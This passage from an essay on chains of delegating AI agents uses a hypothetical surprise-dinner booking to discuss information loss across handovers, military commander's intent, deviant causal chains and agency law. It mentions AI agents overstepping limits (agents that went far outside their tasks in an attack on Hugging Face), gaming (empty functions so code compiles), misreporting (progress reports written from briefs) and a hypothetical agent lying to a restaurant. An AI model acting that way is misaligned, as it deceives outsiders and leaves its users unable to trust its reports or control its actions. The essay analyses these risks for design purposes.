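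On these assumptions, a single agent gets through 20 transactions without a mistake 57% of the time. A chain of agents that handle five transactions each does so 71% of the time, even with three handovers. With 100 transactions, the single agent almost never succeeds, while the chain succeeds about 16% of the time. So a loss of 2% per handover can be well worth accepting.

Anchan and Sen chose those numbers for illustration, but they also ran a real ledger task with one model. From separate measurements of the two drawbacks, they calculated that splitting the work should help from about ten steps. It did help at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they tested nothing shorter, so the crossover point is unconfirmed. The ledger task also suits splitting, because the next agent needs little more than the current balances and a few earlier entries. A dinner has fewer steps, and its conditions can matter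 at any of them.

### Would "don't contact my mother" get through?

Some of the facts in Zeng's briefs were prohibitions, and the JSON format had a heading for them. With the precision instruction, the strong model kept every fact in all 100 briefs through six handovers, including the prohibitions. The scores for other formats are averages over all twelve facts, so they don't show whether prohibitions survived as often as other facts. If each brief had one prohibition and 97.3% of facts survived, the prohibition could be missing from about 32% of the chains (12 × 2.7%) in the extreme case where every lost fact was a prohibition.

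So a capable model can pass a prohibition through many handovers if it is instructed to pass on everything. Ana's assistant instead selected what to include, like the condensing stage in the maths experiments, which kept the numbers and the question. A brief written that way would omit a prohibition, however good the model was, because a prohibition is neither. For a prohibition, *r* may be close to 1 under one instruction and close to 0 under another, so an average wouldn't describe either case.

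The loss is also harder to detect than in mathematics, where a missing relationship usually produces an answer that someone can mark wrong. An agent can search for a restaurant successfully without receiving the prohibition, so the results may not reveal that it was lost.

One remedy is to let the later agent ask for what it needs. Chu and Shen compare this with sending everything in advance. One agent has a manual with *K* yes-or-no entries, and another needs one of them. If the first agent doesn't know which, it has to send on the order of *K* bits to be sure of including the right one. If the second agent first says which entry it needs, the request takes about log₂*K* bits and the answer takes one. For 64 entries, that is 7 bits instead of 64. Their experiment limited messages to 64 tokens. Both Qwen models got all 100 cases right when the question came first, and 74 when the first agent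 had to send entries without knowing the question.

In Ana's case, it would have been enough for the messaging agent to ask, "Is there anyone I shouldn't contact?" But the messaging agent doesn't know there is anything to ask about, whereas the agent in the experiment knew it needed an entry. Models also don't always ask when they should. Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller model, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 cases right, compared with 37 when it wasn't supposed to ask. A designer would probably do better to make the question compulsory before an agent messages anyone outside the chain.

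The October revision by Ao and colleagues suggests that a short report can also show the next agent where to find the details. In their example, a service centre has to find an outside provider for one of twelve appointments. An agent can report whether one particular provider is available, or whether any provider is. The reports are equally short and accurate, but if the second is positive, the coordinator knows which record to open for a name. A brief could likewise include the sentence "Ana's request has conditions about whom to contact, so read it before sending anything." The venue agent could pass on that sentence without learning about the surprise, as long as the messaging agent can open the request.

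## Commander's intent and mission command

Armies have been dealing with a version of Ana's problem for two centuries. A general can't foresee everything a captain will run into, and if the captain has to send back for instructions, they may arrive too late. Many armies therefore tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them choose the method. They call this approach mission command, and the short statement of what to achieve and why is the commander's intent.

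### From Jena to the US Army's manual

After Napoleon beat Prussia at Jena in 1806, reformers rebuilt the Prussian army. According to the U.S. Army doctrine manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), they came to see that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, thought no plan was certain to hold past the first clash with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to give only the most essential orders and leave the tactics to the officers on the spot. He thought a commander who kept intervening took over other people's work until he had more than he could do. The German army wrote this approach, *Auftragstaktik* (roughly "mission tactics"), into its regulations in 1888.

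*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* gives a technical reason for the change, which is that nineteenth-century armies had begun to move so fast and over such long distances that nobody could direct a whole battle from one place.

American practice has more mixed origins, some dating to the Civil War, as War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) points out. In an April 1864 letter, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman that he wanted Joseph Johnston's Confederate army broken up and the enemy's war resources damaged. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see a plan. Sherman replied within a week, restating Grant's aims in his own words and adding that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant.

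The US Army put commander's intent into its main field manual in 1982. In June 2026 it closed the centre responsible for mission command but moved its staff and duties to another command, according to the Army's *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence* (2026).

NATO defines mission command as centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution. Some writers change this to "centralised planning and decentralised execution", and *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* objects that this makes the idea meaningless. Even the Russian army, known for its detailed orders, leaves execution to the troops at the front. The same objection applies to AI agents. An orchestrator that plans the whole dinner and assigns the tasks to subagents has centralised planning and decentralised execution, but mission command would also require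 the subagents to know the aim and have some choice of means.

### Ana's request as a statement of intent

The U.S. Army's manual lets commanders choose their own format for a statement of intent but suggests three parts. The purpose is the broader reason for the operation. Key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, rather than assignments to particular units, and each has its own reason. The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants when the operation is over. The statement should fit into a brief paragraph, and the commander should write it personally. Field Marshal William Slim recalled that in the dozens of orders issued in his name during the Second World War, he drafted only the intention himself.

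Ana could write hers like this:

> Purpose: To surprise my mother on her eightieth birthday with an evening she can enjoy from start to finish. She uses a wheelchair.
>
> Key tasks: Reserve a place where she can get everywhere a guest needs to go, so nobody has to carry her. Seat all 20 of us together, so everyone can celebrate with her. Tell the guests, but keep it secret from her.
>
> End state: Twenty people have had dinner in Lisbon for at most €3,000, and my mother knew nothing about it until she came through the door.

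Most of this was in her original request. But this version describes what her mother needs instead of asking for "step-free access", so it rules out a restaurant whose toilets are down a staircase. It also gives a reason for the prohibition.

Suppose the messaging agent gets this statement along with its brief. It writes to confirm the table and learns that the restaurant has closed for good. With the brief alone, it could only report a failure or pay the deposit anyway. With the statement, it can tell that another restaurant would do, so it can hold back the €600 deposit and look for a place with 20 seats, asking about the toilets as well as the front door. If somebody has already paid the deposit and can't get it back, it can work out that €2,400 remains, or €120 a head. It also has a reason not to tell Ana's mother about the change.

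The statement leaves some questions open, for example whether the dinner has to be on the birthday if the only suitable restaurant is not free until the day after. Ana could have given the date, but there will always be something she didn't think of. The Army tells subordinates to report the new situation and recommend a course of action if they have enough time. If they can't reach the commander, or would lose a fleeting opportunity by waiting, they must depart from their orders. In doubtful cases they should act, provided they stay within the commander's intent.

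That preference for action makes less sense for a dinner. The messaging agent faces no enemy who could exploit a delay, and Ana will probably look at her phone within a few hours, so with a week to go the agent should ask her. If another party wants the last table for 20 in the city, the agent could reserve the table on terms that allow free cancellation and then ask her.

### The rule of two levels

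The Army wants soldiers two levels below a commander to understand the commander's intent and remember it easily. A battalion commander's intent should therefore be clear to the companies and to the platoons below them.

The assistant is one level below Ana, the venue agent two, and the messaging agent three, so under the rule Ana's own statement wouldn't reach the messaging agent. The rule would still help, because each agent that delegates would write its own statement, which would travel two levels. The venue agent would have both Ana's statement and the assistant's, so if the assistant left out the surprise, the venue agent could restore it from Ana's. The messaging agent would miss it only if the assistant and the venue agent both left it out.

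Two copies of the same model might well do that, since whatever made the surprise look irrelevant to the first could have the same effect on the second. The Army's limit of two levels presumably has something to do with how much a soldier can remember, but software needn't stop there. A designer can copy Ana's statement into every brief, which is a form of re-grounding.

### What sixteen company commanders decided

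Officers sometimes fail to act on a commander's intent. In *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) describe this as a problem between remote supervisors and local actors, which also arises in air traffic control and nuclear power plants. The supervisors' plans don't cover every situation the local actors meet, so the local actors have to adapt the plans to fit what they think the supervisors want.

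Shattuck studied this in four active-duty US Army battalions. Each battalion commander received an order from the level above to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander had a week to turn it into orders for the battalion, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. They thought the exercise was practice in writing orders.

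An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the enemy or the terrain kept the companies from carrying out their specific missions, but they could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted overall. In the other, the companies had completed their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to decide how to respond to both. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do, the company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commanders judged whether the answers matched.

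The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 answers, or 53%. In three of those, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected decision by luck. In another three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, the figure drops to 11 of 32, or 34%.

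I think 34% is too low. The Army's manual ranks agreement on the outcome above agreement on how to reach it, so a different decision that served the same end should count as a success. If that describes the three "right lines" cases, the company commanders understood the intent in 14 of 32 cases, or 44%. This is still poor for trained officers who had a written statement and a week to study it. But the study had only sixteen company commanders, answering twice each, and no comparison group working without a statement of intent, so it can't show whether the statements helped.

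The successful officers first worked out where their own and the enemy's forces were, referred to the statement of intent, and planned to coordinate with neighbouring units. The unsuccessful ones generally didn't mention the statement. Some kept to their assigned mission even when an event nearby threatened the whole operation, and some wouldn't act without more information. In a few cases the two levels of command disagreed about the meaning of standard terms such as "delay". How long the officers had worked for their battalion commander, which ranged from a week to 21 months, didn't seem to matter.

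The company commanders had briefed their plans back, much as Sherman did with Grant, so their superiors had a chance to catch misunderstandings. But a plan mostly shows what an officer will do if events go as expected, and in responding to the situation reports the commanders had to say what they would do if events went differently.

Developers could copy this test. They could ask Ana what she would want if the restaurant closed, or if it offered a better room up a flight of stairs, then put the same questions to a messaging agent that has only its brief. Where the answers differ, the brief needs more information. Shattuck's exercise took each battalion two weeks of preparation, but an agent could answer a hundred such questions in an afternoon.

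### Doctrine on paper

Some statements of intent are badly written. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 of them, ranging from 21 to 484 words. At a training centre in California, one brigade commander wrote a long statement that told each unit which ground to take, so a unit that couldn't do its task would fail to meet his intent. When a battalion commander later asked what mattered most, he replied that if this unit got its task wrong, another wouldn't be able to get through, which told the battalion commander what his task was for. Dotterer reports in *Commander's Intent* that Army trainers often watched company commanders give such lengthy guidance under the heading of intent that it was hard to tell from the plan. An orchestrator that has to fill in a heading called "intent" could easily write the same kind of lengthy guidance.

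Armies can also adopt mission command without practising it. General Stephen Townsend, then in charge of the U.S. Army's training and doctrine, said that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", according to the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. War Room, the Army War College's online journal, reports that students at the college blamed overly bureaucratic routines at home bases. Eitan Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011) describes a similar gap between doctrine and practice in the American, British and Israeli armies. A developer can create the same gap by stating the purpose in every brief while telling subagents to follow the instructions exactly and do nothing else.

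### What agents would have to bring

The Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) ask whether machines can meet principles like these. They answer "Yes and No" for several, because the answer depends on what the machine does and on its role alongside people.

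Competence is hard to judge in an AI agent because success at one task is a poor guide to the next. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites METR's tests, in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older could do. An officer's rank and record give a rough idea of what else he can handle. Nichols recommends certifying agents task by task, as armies already do for many skills. Ana's venue agent might then be certified to find restaurants but not to negotiate a refund.

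Orders can be shorter when people share training. The Canadian researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann distinguish explicit intent, which a commander states, from implicit intent, the expectations people share from their training, experience and values. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* recounts that the American strategist John Boyd thought the secret of German command lay in what officers left unstated. The US Army tells commanders not to repeat standard procedures or common knowledge in their orders.

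Copies of one model have had the same training, so they would probably agree on what "delay" means more often than Shattuck's officers did. But Ana may not share their expectations. Every copy would take "the family" to include her mother, and their agreement would be no evidence that Ana meant it that way. The copies also know different things about the task, since only the assistant has seen Ana's prohibition.

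Agents that share training also share weaknesses. Nichols points out that one soldier's bad day doesn't affect a thousand others, whereas a flaw in a model can affect every agent that runs on it. If Ana's assistant asks another copy of itself to check the brief, the copy may overlook the same mistake. A model from another company might catch it, but that model would share less implicit intent with the assistant, so the brief would have to spell out more.

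The Army describes trust between commanders and subordinates as mutual. Commanders delegate more to subordinates whose judgement they have seen, and subordinates take more initiative if they expect the commander to back them when an honest decision turns out badly. Boyd compared the German idea of a mission to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to give him wide freedom in choosing how.

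A user's trust in an agent can rest on testing, and developers can test an agent on far more cases than an officer sees a subordinate handle. The agent's trust in its user may matter less, because an agent has no career to protect. Whether it acts in a doubtful case depends on its training and instructions, and on how Ana treated it last time only if it has been given a memory of that. Ana and the messaging agent also have no shared history. The Army faces a similar problem when it combines units at short notice in combat, and it tells commanders to assume a basic level of trust because everyone has learned the same doctrine.

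Officers are also allowed to depart from orders. The U.S. Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012) says that under *Auftragstaktik*, they had a duty to do whatever the situation required as they personally saw it. The 2019 edition that replaced it tells subordinates to consider whether a departure will serve the higher commander's intent, and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination across the whole operation.

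AI agents can use too little discretion or too much. Tomašev and colleagues worry about agents that pass on any request they receive, while the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face went far outside their tasks. A brief can also state the aim clearly and still mislead an agent about where it is and what its actions will affect. Nichols mentions three Anthropic evaluations that caused real-world incidents after a configuration error gave the models internet access that, according to their prompts, they didn't have. The Army treats shared understanding of the situation as a separate principle from commander's intent.

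Subordinates can depart from an order by refusing it. Dash Dalrymple warns in a 2024 thesis that by delegating decisions to AI, the military may lose the check that human subordinates provide when they refuse an unethical order. The thesis is summarised in *Mission Command*, Air University's guide to research by officers. AI agents can also refuse orders, but that check mostly failed in the attack on Hugging Face.

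Accountability limits how officers use this freedom. In the Army, subordinates answer to their commander for how they use delegated authority, while the commander remains responsible for what they do. Nichols argues that agents pass tasks down the chain without passing on answerability. A commander can replace an agent that fails, but the agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. The prospect of having to explain itself later therefore can't restrain the messaging agent as it might restrain a captain, so a designer has to set more of the limits in advance.

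### How much to leave open

Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, nonetheless thinks the military should command agents as subordinates instead of using them as tools. He proposes year-long trials in which ten people run each unit of agents. The trials would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and exclude physical force. The agents' orders would state beforehand when to abort and when to refer a decision upwards. His evidence comes from his hobby of running dozens of agents in his basement to buy underpriced computer hardware, and he admits that only he audits the results.

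Hepworth and colleagues also want to move from control towards command. They think "meaningful human control", a common standard in debates about autonomous weapons, assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every step. As machines become more capable, supervising them this closely would waste much of what they can do.

Other writers would give machines less discretion. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* accepts that armies may delegate some functions for speed but calls for human oversight of the action itself, with ways to intervene and a clear line between human and machine authority. Air University also summarises a 2025 thesis by Matthew North, who argues that commanders can't give AI free rein over targeting because it can't weigh matters such as the risk to civilians. The worry about discretion also applies to Ana's agents,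 even though they won't harm civilians. It may not be safe to give an agent the same freedom as a trained officer if the agent lacks the officer's training or accountability.

I think this is a good argument against giving agents wide discretion, but not against telling them the purpose. Armies combine the two because an officer who is cut off from headquarters needs both. A software designer can tell an agent the purpose without giving it discretion. Even with no discretion, the messaging agent that knows the dinner is a surprise can notice that its instructions would spoil it, stop, and report the problem.

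Knowing the purpose carries some risk. An agent trying to give Ana's mother a wonderful evening might call Ana's colleagues to ask whether anyone has a large dining room. But a designer can prevent that by limiting whom the agent can contact, and not telling it about the birthday would be a clumsy way to do so.

Anthropic's published advice on briefs is closer to detailed orders than to mission command. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) recommends giving each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The company had learned this from vague briefs, such as a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, which led one subagent to look into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The list has no separate item for the user's reason, and an objective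 such as "find a restaurant for 20" can leave it out. However, Anthropic's general prompting advice does recommend giving the reason for an instruction. Its example is a ban on ellipses, which works better when the prompt explains that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them.

Armies have had the same trouble with vague orders. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his commanders a target and a route, told them not to signal for more men or vehicles, and left the rest to them. Each commander knew what the army wanted but not what the other brigades were about to do, and at one point a brigade stood and watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later regretted giving the brigades so much independence.

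The US Army therefore varies how much control it uses within a single operation. The landing phase of an air assault needs exact timing, so its orders are detailed, but the orders for moving on the ground afterwards can leave more to the people carrying them out. The Army also suggests tighter control where the risk is high or the people involved haven't yet built trust. Ana can leave the choice of restaurant fairly open, since she can still change it before anyone pays, but nobody can take back a message once it is sent. So she could let the venue agent consider any restaurant in Lisbon but give the messaging agent a fixed list of people to write to. The messaging agent should still know that the dinner is a surprise, in case somebody has put her mother's number on the list.

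## Right results by unintended routes

Three of the company commanders in Shattuck's exercise misread the situation and still reached the decision their superior wanted. A chain of AI agents can also reach the right result by luck. Ana's dinner might take place on the right day because two agents made mistakes about the date that cancelled out.

Philosophers call the route to such a result a deviant causal chain. Ana's intention causes what she intended, but not in a way that makes it an intentional achievement. She may not mind this year, but if she uses the same agents for her father's birthday, she can't count on the mistakes cancelling out again.

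### The climber and the wild pigs

The problem comes from the causal theory of action, which owes most to the philosopher Donald Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains the theory with the example of Larry, who goes to the barber because he wants a haircut. Suppose he also wants a cream soda and believes the barber sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but he goes for the haircut. Davidson thought the difference had to be causal, meaning that only the desire for a haircut made Larry go. On this theory, behaviour is intentional if the person's reasons for it also cause it.

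Davidson saw that this account is incomplete. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. This so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His reasons caused exactly the movement that would get him what he wanted, but he didn't let go intentionally.

In another case, which Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses. The shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted the victim dead and his attempt caused the death, but it seems wrong to say that he killed the victim intentionally.

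The climber's chain goes wrong before he has done anything, so there is no action. Philosophers call this primary or basic deviance. The gunman does act, since he fires on purpose, but his chain goes wrong between the shot and the death, which is called secondary or consequential deviance.

Ana would be in the climber's position if she had typed her request, meant to send it, and felt so nervous about deceiving her mother that her thumb slipped onto the send button. Otherwise, her agents act only after she has acted, so a fluke further down the chain is more like the gunman's. An agent's own step could still go wrong in the climber's way, if agents have intentions. For example, the messaging agent might decide to confirm the table and then write such a long justification that it reaches its text limit, which triggers a backup routine that confirms every open booking.

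Davidson required that reasons cause an action "in the right way", but he thought it hopeless to specify what that way is. Keil defends this pessimism in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution. The attempted solutions still help us judge a chain of agents, because each identifies something that can go wrong.

### When the chain runs through somebody else

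Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intention from her brain and stimulates her nerves so that her body makes the movement she intends. If she had intended a different movement, the neurophysiologist would have produced that one. Peacocke still doesn't count the movement as her action, because he thinks people have to originate their own actions. He therefore requires that the chain from intention to movement not pass through another person's intentions.

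*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* calls this exclusion arbitrary and compares Peacocke's case with one of John Bishop's, in which an assistant holds the wires that connect some of a patient's nerves. Each of her movements depends on the assistant's deliberate action, but it is hard to deny that she is moving her own arm.

Bishop calls chains that run through a second agent's action "heteromesial", roughly "with another in the middle". He accepts some of these chains, and uses feedback to distinguish the assistant's case from the neurophysiologist's. A person raising her arm gets signals about where the arm is and what the muscles are doing, and she uses them to correct the movement as it happens. Those signals still reach the patient's brain when the assistant holds the wires, but when the neurophysiologist is in charge, they reach only him, if anyone. Bishop therefore adds the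 condition that if feedback returns to anyone, it must return to the person whose intention started the movement.

This doesn't quite work, as *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* shows. The neurophysiologist could pass the signals on to the patient, so that both get feedback. The feedback could also be false. Suppose the patient steers her hand by what she sees, but mirrors and fake images mislead her, and her hand goes where she meant it to by accident. Her intention caused the movement and information came back to her, so Bishop's conditions are met.

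Ana could get feedback of that kind too. If the messaging agent writes its progress reports from its brief instead of from the restaurant's replies, she will read "Table for 20 confirmed" whatever the restaurant has said. She might change her instructions in response and believe she was steering the whole process.

### Is every subdelegated result deviant?

Peacocke proposed his rule for movements of a person's own body, such as the movements of Ana's thumbs. What she does through others is a further result of those movements, which the rule doesn't cover. If it did, Ana could never intentionally book a dinner through anyone, human or machine, yet people intentionally get others to do things all the time.

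A better reply to the worry is that Ana's plan already includes the other agents. The patient's plan to move her arm didn't include the neurophysiologist, whereas Ana wrote to her assistant so that it would act. Buckareff (2025) gives this reply some support in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, since he thinks a second agent's involvement undermines a person's action particularly when she isn't knowingly cooperating with that agent.

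Ana has never heard of the messaging agent, so she isn't knowingly cooperating with it in particular. But plans are partial, and hers can leave room for whatever help the assistant needs without naming the helpers. Someone who hires a wedding planner expects there to be a florist. (Whether Ana has also given those helpers permission to act for her is a separate matter.)

The reply covers only agents working on Ana's plan. Buckareff compares two ways of intervening in someone's brain while he makes a decision. The decision remains his own if a reliable implant replaces damaged tissue, or if neuroscientists have pledged always to help him do what he wants. The neuroscientists then share responsibility for the decision. But neuroscientists who ensure an outcome they want for themselves take the decision away from him. This can happen even when the two sides' intentions don't match exactly. In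 one of Buckareff's examples, Maria intends to give money to Oxfam, while a neuroscientist called Mary ensures that Maria gives to a famine relief organisation and doesn't care which.

Suppose the venue agent belongs to a booking platform that passes on only choices that lead to its partner restaurants. Ana might get a restaurant that suits her in every way, but only because her wishes and the platform's happened to agree. Even if the venue agent is a program with no intentions of its own, it could be carrying out the platform's. Buckareff considers a device that carries out a person's intentions only when they fit its designer's, and concludes that the device implements the designer's intentions by proxy. His argument concerns brains, so it doesn't transfer directly to bookings, but it gives a reason to ask whose aim an agent is serving even when the result is right.

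### Three tests

One of Alfred Mele's proposals is that the intention must be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing in between. This condition can apply to Ana pressing "send", but not to anything her agents do afterwards. The proposals that compare the result with her plan, vary her intention or measure control over the route are easier to extend to the agents' actions.

Mele treats the content of an intention as a plan, which can include the person's intended route as well as the goal. On this view, someone brings about a further result intentionally only if it happens roughly as planned. Suppose a gunman misses, but his shot stampedes a herd of pigs that tramples his victim to death. He didn't kill the victim intentionally, because his plan didn't involve the pigs.

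This plan test has trouble with very simple plans. *The contours of control* (Shepherd, 2013) gives the example of Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who intends to swing hard and hit a home run. He shuts his eyes and swings, and the ball lands just beyond the fence. Everything went according to plan, but he succeeded by luck. A short request to an AI agent is often this simple, with a goal and hardly any detail about how to reach it.

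Peacocke and Bishop test whether the behaviour would have been different if the intention had been different. The gunman's case fails this test, because the pigs would have trampled the victim even if he had meant only to wound the victim in the leg. Lederman and Mahowald's rough test for relaying content works the same way. The test can be too lenient, since the neurophysiologist's patient passes it although Peacocke denies that she acted. It can also be too strict. If a restaurant's private room comes only with a set menu for 20, Ana would have got the same booking if she had asked for 19, but the booking is not deviant.

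Shepherd's own test is for control, which he measures by how often a person succeeds when the intention stays fixed and the circumstances vary. If Bill throws 100 darts at the bullseye and hits it 11 times, his control at that level of precision is 0.11. He may also land 46 darts within an inch and 82 within five inches, so the measure depends on how close he has to get. If we tested Frankie by making the pitch a little faster or an inch higher, or by tiring his muscles slightly, he would nearly always miss.

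According to Shepherd, a success is free of deviance if it is within the person's normal range over a large and well-chosen set of circumstances and came about by the route that normally produces such successes. The climber's case therefore counts as deviant, since people who get unnerved don't generally drop things at the moment they mean to.

A method needn't have a high success rate for its successes to be non-deviant. When a basketball player who makes half his free throws sinks one, the success isn't deviant. If the venue agent asks for a table at a restaurant that is nearly always full and gets one, it was lucky, but it got the table in the ordinary way.

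The control test depends heavily on which circumstances are included. Shepherd mentions an amateur who plays well in his own pub with his own darts but much worse elsewhere. Similarly, an agent that books perfectly through one website may fail on every other. The test also has to treat the agents as extensions of Ana. Shepherd finds it plausible that relevant tools count as part of a person's physical make-up, but he doesn't discuss tools that choose their own methods.

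### Four dinners on 5 June

Suppose Ana asks for Saturday 5 June, and her assistant reports, "Dinner for 20 on 5 June, €2,900." That report could be true in any of the following cases.

The venue agent takes the date from the wrong entry in Ana's calendar, a concert on 12 June. The messaging agent then misreads the restaurant's calendar by one row and books the table for a week earlier, 5 June. The result fits Ana's plan if the plan is only to have dinner on 5 June, as Frankie's home run fitted his, but not if the plan includes her agents passing on the date she gave. The variation test rules the case out more clearly, because the agents would have booked 5 June whatever date she had asked for. The control test also rules it out, since neither mistake normally leads to the right day.

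In the next case, the only suitable restaurant is full. The messaging agent means to ask the restaurant whether its back room holds 20, but it sends the question to a choir that has reserved the room for that evening. The choir's organiser, thinking the restaurant has double-booked, cancels the reservation. When the agent checks again, it finds the room free and books it.

This case resembles the wild pigs because nobody planned it, and a stray message would rarely clear a room in similar situations. But the gunman did nothing more after the pigs started running, whereas the messaging agent still had to notice the free room and take it. Checking for cancellations is an ordinary part of finding a table. Ana therefore seems to have got the room intentionally through her agents, although neither she nor they got rid of the choir intentionally. The variation test misses the fluke if we change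 only the number of guests, because the agent would have booked a table for 18 if Ana had asked for one.

Now suppose the restaurant quotes €3,400, and the messaging agent gets the price down to €2,900 by falsely saying that the dinner is raising money for charity. The result depends little on luck. The agent might have told a bigger lie if Ana's limit had been lower, and the same lie may work at most restaurants, so the case can pass both the variation test and the control test. Only the plan test can exclude it, and only if Ana's plan includes limits she never wrote down. It presumably does, because she would reject the lie if anyone described it to her.

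The agents that translated Bun took a similar route when they used empty functions to get code to compile, and Sumner rejected it once he knew. In both cases the agents chose the route, so it was not an accident. It was deviant only in relation to the person whose plan they were supposed to carry out.

In the last case, Ana tells her assistant to have someone phone the restaurant. Nobody answers, so the messaging agent uses the booking form on the website. This departs from the plan on a strict reading of the plan test, but phoning was only a means to getting a table. The control test counts in the agent's favour, because Shepherd thinks being in control involves being ready for difficulties. An agent that kept ringing until the restaurant had filled up would have had less control over the result, even though it followed the plan more closely.

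Ana might have had a reason to want a phone call, though. If she wanted somebody to ask about the toilets before booking, the website form gives no chance to do that, so the new method no longer fits her plan.

No single test classifies all four cases correctly. The control test gives sensible answers when luck was involved, but it does not rule out the lie about charity. The plan test can rule it out, but only if someone specifies what Ana would have rejected.

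### Changing the request in ten ways

The variation test has the advantage that developers can run it. They give the chain altered versions of Ana's request, with simulated restaurants and contacts so that nobody gets a real message, and check whether the outcome changes to match each version.

Take the chain with the two calendar mistakes. Suppose it also loses Ana's instruction not to contact her mother, but her mother happens not to be in the contact group labelled "family". The real dinner goes perfectly. The developer then makes ten changes to the request, one at a time, each of which ought to change what the agents do. The results, invented for illustration, might look like this:

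| Change to Ana's request | Changes tried | Times the outcome follows |
|---|---|---|
| Date: 29 May, 12 June or 19 June | 3 | 0 |
| Guests: 12, 16 or 24 | 3 | 3 |
| Spending limit: €2,000 or €2,500 | 2 | 2 |
| City: Porto | 1 | 1 |
| Her mother should get the details too | 1 | 0 |

The outcome follows the request in six of the ten cases. That total is not very informative because it depends on which changes the developer picked. With one date instead of three and two more cities, the same chain could score eight. The separate rows are more useful because they show that the chain responds to the number of guests, the limit and the city, but not to the date or to what Ana says about her mother, even though it got both of those right for the real dinner.

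The changes have to require a different outcome. Raising the limit to €4,000 would be a poor test, because a €2,900 dinner would still fit. Running each version several times also helps, since a model can respond differently to the same request. An agent that picked one of four Saturdays at random would match the requested date a quarter of the time.

A result can still pass the test when two mistakes cancel out. Suppose Ana writes 5 June as 5/6, with the day first, as people do in Portugal. The venue agent reads this in the American order, as 6 May. It then writes the date to the messaging agent in the Portuguese order, as 6/5. The messaging agent also reads dates in the American order, so it books 5 June.

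This works for 7/8 and 3/11 as well, and a date like 19/6 can only be read one way. So whenever Ana changes the date, the booking changes with it. By the variation test, and by the control test under present conditions, the chain isn't deviant. The two misreadings work like a code that both agents happen to share. But if a developer corrects how only one of the agents reads dates, the booking moves to 6 May. Whether the route counts as reliable therefore depends on whether the set of circumstances includes software updates, which it probably should for agents whose developers change them every few weeks.

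### What a longer chain adds

More handovers create more chances for mistakes to cancel out. If a condition has only two possible values, such as lunch or dinner, and each handover independently swaps them with probability *p*, the right value arrives after *n* handovers with probability ½(1 + (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ). The probability that the value was never swapped is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The difference between the two is the probability that mistakes occurred and cancelled out.

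If *p* is 0.1, the right value arrives 82% of the time after two handovers, and only about one in 80 of these successes is due to cancelling mistakes. After six handovers it arrives 63% of the time, and about one success in six is due to cancelling mistakes. The chain is still right more often than not, but Ana's request now has less effect on the outcome. Asking for dinner instead of lunch raises the chance of getting dinner by only 26 percentage points, from 37% to 63%.

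An error rate of 10% is high, though. Zeng's strong model had an error rate below 1% when told to be precise, and even at 1%, only about one success in 650 after six handovers would be due to cancelling mistakes. Mistakes about a date or a name cancel much less often, because there are many wrong values and only one right one. With capable models that copy their instructions, mistakes should rarely cancel out, even in long chains.

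A longer chain is more likely to produce the other kinds of deviance if it has more agents that choose their own methods or deal with outsiders. Any agent that can send messages could send one to the wrong choir, and any that can negotiate could invent a charity. The risk of these kinds of deviance depends more on what the agents are allowed to do than on the number of handovers, so one agent that can write to anybody is a greater risk than five that only pass on Ana's words.

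If every agent does its step properly, adding another doesn't make the route deviant. But it can make a deviant route harder to find, because only final messages go back up the chain. The messaging agent's record might contain the whole lie about charity, while the venue agent receives "negotiated a group discount" and the assistant tells Ana only the price. The assistant might have been just as likely to lie if it had made the booking itself, but then the lie would have been in the conversation of the agent that reports to her.

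Running the chain on altered requests would expose the calendar mistakes without anyone reading the agents' records. It might not expose the lie, because the lie would still result in dinners within the limit. To find the lie, someone has to read what the messaging agent wrote to the restaurant.

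## Subagents in the law of agency

A chain of agents can book the right dinner by an ordinary route and still act without permission. Ana let her assistant spend money on her card but didn't say whether it could pass that permission on. Merchants, shipowners and banks had the same problem with human agents long before software existed, and courts have worked out rules for it.

### What makes someone an agent

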